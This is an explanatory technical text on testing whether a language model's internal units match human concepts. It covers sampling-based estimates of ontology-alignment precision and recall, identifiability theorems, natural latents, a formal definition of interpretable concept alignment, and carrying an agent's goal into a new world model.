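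Some concepts carry over to new data. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) trained linear probes on simulated traffic scenes and tested them on real photographs. The probes for the presence and number of pedestrians worked extremely well in most cases. Both are simple visual facts, and all the pedestrians were about five metres away. "Gives medical advice" may be more like these concepts than like the reliability of an answer, which depends on what the model knows about each subject, but nobody can tell from the original probing set.

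The company can test for this by leaving out one product line, language or type of customer at a time when it selects a unit, then scoring the unit on the part it left out. It should also test the unit on long conversations with many turns. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn ones, and a probing set of single replies contains neither. IoU may drop only because the concept is rarer in the test data, so the company should also compare recall and the false positive rate.

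### Estimating alignment precision from judged matches

Sampling also works for a whole alignment. Van Hage, Isaac and Aleksovski (2007, *EON2007 Proceedings*) describe its use on two agricultural thesauri in the OAEI's 2006 campaign. Five matchers together had proposed 31,112 different matches, but volunteers could reliably judge only a few hundred a day.

Alignment precision depends only on the proposals, so a random sample of them is enough to estimate it. For n judged matches, they use a 95% margin of

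δ = 1/√n

The margin of error comes from the normal approximation with p = 0.5, where it is widest. With 250 judged matches, it is 6.3 percentage points, compared with 8.6 from Hoeffding's inequality. Samples of that size can distinguish two matchers only if their precisions differ by at least about 8.9 points, for example 50% and 59% but not 50% and 55%.

They divided the proposals into three groups, or strata:

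| Stratum | Proposals | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| Names of living organisms | 18,399 | 18,399 |
| Biology and chemistry | 2,403 | 250 |
| Everything else | 10,310 | 650 |

Van Hage and colleagues could judge all the matches between organism names semi-automatically, because a simple rule settled them. Biology and chemistry needed specialist judges. The overall precision is the average of the three strata's precisions, weighted by size. Van Hage and colleagues report a maximum margin of 3.8 points for this average, but their own formula gives 2.7. The standard formula, which also weights each stratum's error by its size, gives 1.3. That margin is for all the proposals pooled, and a single matcher's margin would be wider because fewer of the judged matches are its own.

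A company with 40 proposed matches can review them all. With 2,000, it could treat the matches that trigger alarms as a separate stratum, review all of those, and sample the rest. The upper limit on precision that Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt derive from contradictions requires no reviewers, but it can't show that precision is high.

### Why alignment recall is harder

Alignment recall also depends on the correct matches that nobody proposed, so estimating it requires a random sample of all the correct matches. Drawing pairs at random and keeping the correct ones is impractical when correct pairs are rare. In the OAEI's anatomy task, only about 1,500 of nine million possible pairs are correct, or one in 6,000, so finding 100 correct pairs this way would mean judging about 600,000.

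Van Hage and colleagues suggest restricting the work to one topic, such as steam engines. Judges compare each vocabulary's concepts on that topic with every concept in the other vocabulary. This gives a complete reference for the topic, but matches there may be easier or harder to find than elsewhere, and the sample slightly favours matchers that use the ontologies' structure.

Relative recall, which the OAEI (2008) used, can stand in for true recall and takes less work to measure. It divides the number of correct matches that one system found by the number that any system found. In the earlier example, 45 of the company's 50 concepts had an acceptable counterpart, and its method found 30 of them. Suppose a second method finds 20, of which 12 are among the 30. Together they find 38, so the first method's relative recall is 30/38, or 0.79, while its true recall is 30/45, or 0.67. Relative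 recall is always at least as high as true recall because it leaves out the correct matches that every system missed. If both methods search the same dictionary, they will probably miss many of the same concepts.

Comparing two methods is easier than measuring the recall of either. *Comparison of Ontology Alignment Systems Across Single Matching Task* (Mohammadi, Atashin and colleagues, 2018) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the matches that one system got right and the other didn't, so reviewers don't need to know what both missed. Here, only the first method found 18 of these matches, and only the second found the other 8. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the lead of 30 to 20 isn't significant at the usual 5% level. With more than two methods, the company also has to correct for the number of comparisons, just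 as it does when it searches many units.

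## When theory guarantees that a counterpart exists

Sampling bounds limit the error in unit A's score, but they don't show whether the model had to contain a counterpart for medical advice. If the best unit found has an IoU of 0.55, the search may have missed a better one, or there may be no better one. Several theorems are relevant to this question, but each holds only under certain conditions, so the company has to check whether its model meets them.

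### Two explanations of the same data

Concepts are identifiable if the available data determine them uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as renaming. Even unlimited data may not be enough.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers per text. One is h, how medical the text is, and the other is g, how strongly it tells the reader to do something. Suppose also that h and g are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

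u = (h + g)/√2

v = (h − g)/√2

The variable u is high for medical advice, and v is high for medical facts without advice. Rotating independent normal variables of equal variance gives independent normal variables again, so u and v have exactly the same distribution as h and g. Either pair could be the underlying concepts. Both fit the activity perfectly, and more texts won't show which pair is right. Matching by relations alone has the same problem when the relations are symmetric.

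With a different distribution, there may be no tie. Suppose h and g are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. Then u is −√2, 0 or √2, and v is 0 whenever u is nonzero. Since u and v depend on each other, a researcher looking for independent concepts would reject them and keep h and g.

The company has labelled texts, so it could fit the direction u in either case. Identifiability matters more for methods that list units without using labels, such as sparse autoencoders, where it affects whether medical advice appears as one unit or is spread over two.

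### A general theorem about uniqueness

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, put many such problems into a common form. Concepts are hidden variables with some probability distribution, and a "mixing" process turns their values into the network's activity. The researcher sees only the activity. Their main theorem has three assumptions:

1. Any allowed concept distribution can occur with any allowed mixing process.
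2. Every allowed distribution covers all possible combinations of concept values, and they all agree on which sets of values have zero probability.
3. The mixing process is a continuous function that never gives two combinations of concepts the same result. Random noise may follow, but it must be the same kind of noise in every case, and it must not make different distributions look identical.

A recoding of the concepts, such as a rotation, may turn one allowed distribution into another. Switching to another allowed mixing process may cancel the recoding. If every recoding that meets both conditions is harmless, the concepts are identifiable up to those recodings.

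In the example with h and g, suppose the mixing process can be any reversible linear map. It can then cancel any rotation. A rotation also turns independent normal variables into independent normal variables, so it does both, and the concepts aren't identifiable. If the concepts are independent with variance 1 and at most one of them is normal, the only recodings that do both are changes of order and sign. (The paper's statement mentions only the order, but flipping a sign also passes both tests.)

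Sparse autoencoders are closer to another case, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. At most s concepts are active at once, and each adds a multiple of its own direction to the activity. The directions are identifiable up to order and scale if no set of 2s or fewer of them is linearly dependent. For s = 2, this condition rules out cases such as w₁ + w₂ = w₃ + w₄, where a text with concepts 1 and 2 can produce the same activity as a text with concepts 3 and 4.

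Ordinary autoencoder training doesn't enforce this condition, and Squires and Ravikumar note that the usual class of sparse autoencoders lacks the guarantee. This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that two training runs can share only about 30% of their features.

Checking exactly whether a finished dictionary meets the condition is computationally hard in general. A quicker check uses μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions, because the condition holds whenever μ < 1/(2s − 1). But with 16,000 directions in a layer of 3,584 numbers, μ is at least 0.0147 however the directions are arranged, so the quicker check can never confirm the condition for more than 34 active concepts.

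The second assumption also conflicts with the company's ontology. If every dosage instruction is medical advice, the combination "dosage without advice" never occurs, so the distribution doesn't cover all combinations. Chanin and colleagues found feature absorption in data with this kind of structure.

Real autoencoders also reconstruct a layer's activity imperfectly, which suggests that the layer doesn't exactly fit the assumed form. Squires and Ravikumar leave this case to future work. Even a unique list of variables might not include a particular human concept, such as "gives medical advice".

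### How many labels a match needs

In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) assume that each human concept has a counterpart. They start from causal representation learning, a family of methods that try to recover the variables that generated the data. They assume that the method has succeeded and that each concept is a transformation of exactly one learned variable. They then only need to find which variable goes with which concept.

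Their method predicts each concept from all the learned variables at once. A penalty pushes the weights of most variables to zero, and the variable with the largest remaining weights becomes the match. If two concepts claim the same variable, a final step chooses the best one-to-one assignment. The number of labelled examples that suffices is

n ≥ 64c²σ²(p + √(8p·ln(d/δ)) + 8·ln(d/δ)) / E²

where d is the number of learned variables, p the number of terms used to describe each one's effect, σ the noise in the labels, δ the permitted chance of any wrong match, and E half the size of the true weights. The constant c depends on how correlated the variables are. If p = 1 and no two variables have a correlation above 1/28, c is about 4.4.

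With σ = 0.5, true weights of 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 63,000 labels for 10 variables and 141,000 for 16,000 variables. The number of labels only slightly more than doubles for 1,600 times as many variables because d appears inside a logarithm, as in the union bound.

In practice, far fewer labels were enough. The table shows the share of wrong matches for the linear version of the method, averaged over 50 runs. The first dataset is synthetic and has ten variables, and the second contains computer-generated pictures of objects.

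| Data and representation method | 10 labels | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, DMS-VAE | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic, iVAE | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Pictures, CITRIS-VAE | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pictures, iVAE | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second row shows that a right match can still be a poor one. With 10,000 labels, iVAE has no wrong matches, but the matched variables explain only about 28% of the variation in the concepts. For the synthetic data, the "right" match is simply the assignment with the highest correlations on a test set, so zero errors means only that the method agrees with that assignment.

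The company can test whether the correlation between every pair of variables is below the limit of 1/14, or about 0.07. Its units would probably fail, since units A and B have a correlation of 0.44 if every text that activates B also activates A. The guarantee would then no longer apply, but the method may still work, because it made few errors in Fokkema and colleagues' simulations even with quite high correlations. The theorem also assumes a numerical concept with normally distributed noise, which yes-or-no labels don't satisfy.

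The most important assumption is that each concept has its own learned variable. The company can't rely on this assumption, because it wants to find out whether it is true.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, derive the existence of a counterpart from conditions on how two agents model the same data. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but each explains them with different hidden variables, or latents. The theory uses two conditions:

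- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known, so the latent accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out the latent.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. One example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk provide almost no further information about a distant one.

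The central theorem is that if Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. A short argument works when the conditions hold exactly:

1. Fix a value of Λ. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent.
2. By redundancy, Λ′ can be computed from X₁ as f₁(X₁) and from X₂ as f₂(X₂), and the two results are always equal.
3. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant.
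4. So Λ′ has a single value for each value of Λ.

For the company, Λ′ would be the human concept, which must satisfy redundancy, and Λ would be the model's latent, which must satisfy mediation.

A second theorem covers the case where Alice doesn't know which latent Bob uses. If her latent satisfies mediation, it is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if it also satisfies redundancy. Redundancy is necessary because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his latent. Both satisfy mediation trivially, so Alice's latent has to be computable from each.

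### Allowing for error

Real data meet these conditions only approximately. Let ε_med be the information, in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known. Let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing only one of them. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where H(Λ′ | Λ) is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known. It is zero if Λ determines Λ′ completely.

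Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is whether most of the first 1,000 flips were heads. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med = 0. The first batch determines Λ′ exactly. The second nearly determines it unless the bias is close to one half, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem therefore limits the uncertainty about Λ′ given the bias to 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting each batch's error separately lowers this limit to 0.058, and a direct calculation gives an actual value of about 0.04. Since Λ′ has 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with, knowing the bias removes nearly all of it.

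The same formula gives a much weaker guarantee for a rare concept. Suppose 400 of 10,000 conversations contain medical advice. In 200 of them it appears in both halves, in 100 only in the first half and in 100 only in the second. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two halves, and suppose that nothing else in one half helps to predict advice in the other. Each half then leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether the conversation contains medical advice. Even if the model's latent satisfies mediation perfectly, the limit is 0.16 bits. The concept has only 0.24 bits of uncertainty in total, so two thirds of it could remain.

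The company can check redundancy by training a classifier to predict the label from one half of each conversation. The classifier's average log loss on new conversations, in bits, estimates an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty about the label. A broad concept such as "this is a conversation about health" would probably do better than one that can depend on a single sentence.

### Natural latents in trained networks

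Wentworth and Lorell report no experiments on trained networks. They point to general signs that different networks learn similar representations, but this isn't a test of mediation or redundancy.

Mediation is harder to check than redundancy. A researcher could look for information that the two halves still share once the latent is known, and any such information would count against mediation. But texts can be related in many ways, so a test that finds none might just be too weak.

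A language model's complete stored activity is one latent that satisfies mediation exactly, because it contains everything the model uses from the first half of a conversation when writing the second half. But it also preserves nearly all of the first half, so it is unsurprising that the medical advice concept can be computed from it. The theorem guarantees only that some function of the latent computes the concept. That function might be very complicated, and it need not correspond to a neuron, a direction or any other single unit.

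Agreement on predictions is another difficult assumption. A language model and the company's staff almost certainly don't assign the same probabilities to conversations, and nobody can write down the staff's probabilities to compare them. The error formula allows for small failures of mediation and redundancy, but not of agreement. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (johnswentworth, 2024) had already described this kind of fragility.

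The theorem would apply more widely if it needed only a weaker form of redundancy, in which X₁ adds almost nothing about the latent once X₂ is known, and vice versa. This would work if, whenever a latent meets the weaker condition, another meets the stricter one with errors only a few times larger. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that such a latent always exists, but Alfred and Jeremy, who post on the forum LessWrong, found a fatal flaw in it. They still believe the claim but could not find a proof. In their numerical searches with variables of two or three values, the stricter latent's total error was never more than about 1.82 times the weaker one's. Small cases like these are limited evidence about something as complex as text.

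### When a human can recognise the counterpart

A counterpart is of little use if nobody can recognise it. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines a property that makes recognition possible, which it calls alignment. In this sense, alignment is a property of the map from human concepts to units, not a set of correspondences. The paper imagines that a person has one knob for each concept, turns a knob and watches which units respond. If the person can tell which unit belongs to which knob, the concept's name can be transferred to the unit.

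The definition requires each interpretable unit Mⱼ to have the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G, Nⱼ)

where G is a single human concept and Nⱼ is independent noise. Every concept needs at least one unit, and there are two further conditions:

- D1: if someone holds G fixed and forcibly changes all the other concepts, Mⱼ stays the same.
- D2: on average, Mⱼ always rises or always falls as G increases.

D1 alone isn't enough. Suppose a unit responds only to how urgent a message is, and its activity is 0.2 for low urgency, 0.9 for medium and 0.4 for high. The unit meets D1, but someone varying the urgency would struggle to make sense of why its activity rises and then falls. For a yes-or-no concept, D2 requires only that the unit's average activity differ between the two cases.

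D1 rules out concept leakage, in which a unit carries information about something it isn't supposed to represent. In one example, a network learns the shape and size of figures from fully labelled images, with every figure in the centre. It is then shown figures near the corners. If a classifier can tell from the "shape" and "size" outputs which corner a figure is near, position has leaked into them. Accuracy on the original labels can't reveal this leakage, because position never varied in those images. Marconato and colleagues prove that a representation that meets their definition can't leak in this way.

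The company can test D1 by editing texts. It could change a reply's language, tone or product while keeping the medical advice, and check that unit A's activity stays the same. Then it could remove only the advice and check that the activity falls. One failed check shows that the unit violates D1, but passing any number of checks doesn't prove that it always satisfies D1.

Some concepts can't be changed separately. For example, heating a piece of metal also changes its colour. Marconato and colleagues extend the definition to such causal links and to blocks of variables, such as the coordinates of a position. Logical links are different, because no edit can add dosage instructions without adding medical advice. The company would probably have to treat the two as one block.

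The definition also covers only one direction, from the human concept to the unit. The gender neuron in *Parasite Features* would satisfy it perfectly without affecting the model's output. Because the definition is not an existence theorem, it gives the company a standard to test against but doesn't guarantee that any unit will meet it.

### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

A related problem arises when an agent's goal refers to states of its old model of the world, but the agent adopts a new model with different states. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a map φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states, weighted by these probabilities.

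To find φ, the method also fits a reverse map. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, translates the prediction back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. It does the same starting from the old model, and also compares the two models' predictions of what the agent will see. It then adjusts both maps to minimize the total difference.

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns the corridor has five cells. The best of ten runs gave the map below. The last column applies the same map to an invented goal of standing in the third of the four cells.

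| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Value, goal "right end" | Value, goal "third cell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over because both corridors have a right end. It is less clear whether the invented goal does, because the middle cell of the new corridor has no exact counterpart in the old one.

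De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite list of states, assumes that the agent's actions and senses stay the same, and becomes impractical for large models. To use it, the company would need two tables of how each state leads to others, one for its own concepts and one for the language model, and it has neither.

The method also doesn't guarantee that a good translation exists. It always returns the best map it finds, even if the two models have little in common. In the corridor example, it is easy to see that the result is sensible. With two unfamiliar models, a researcher would have to judge the map by how much the models' predictions still differ, and compare that with the result for a deliberately scrambled model.
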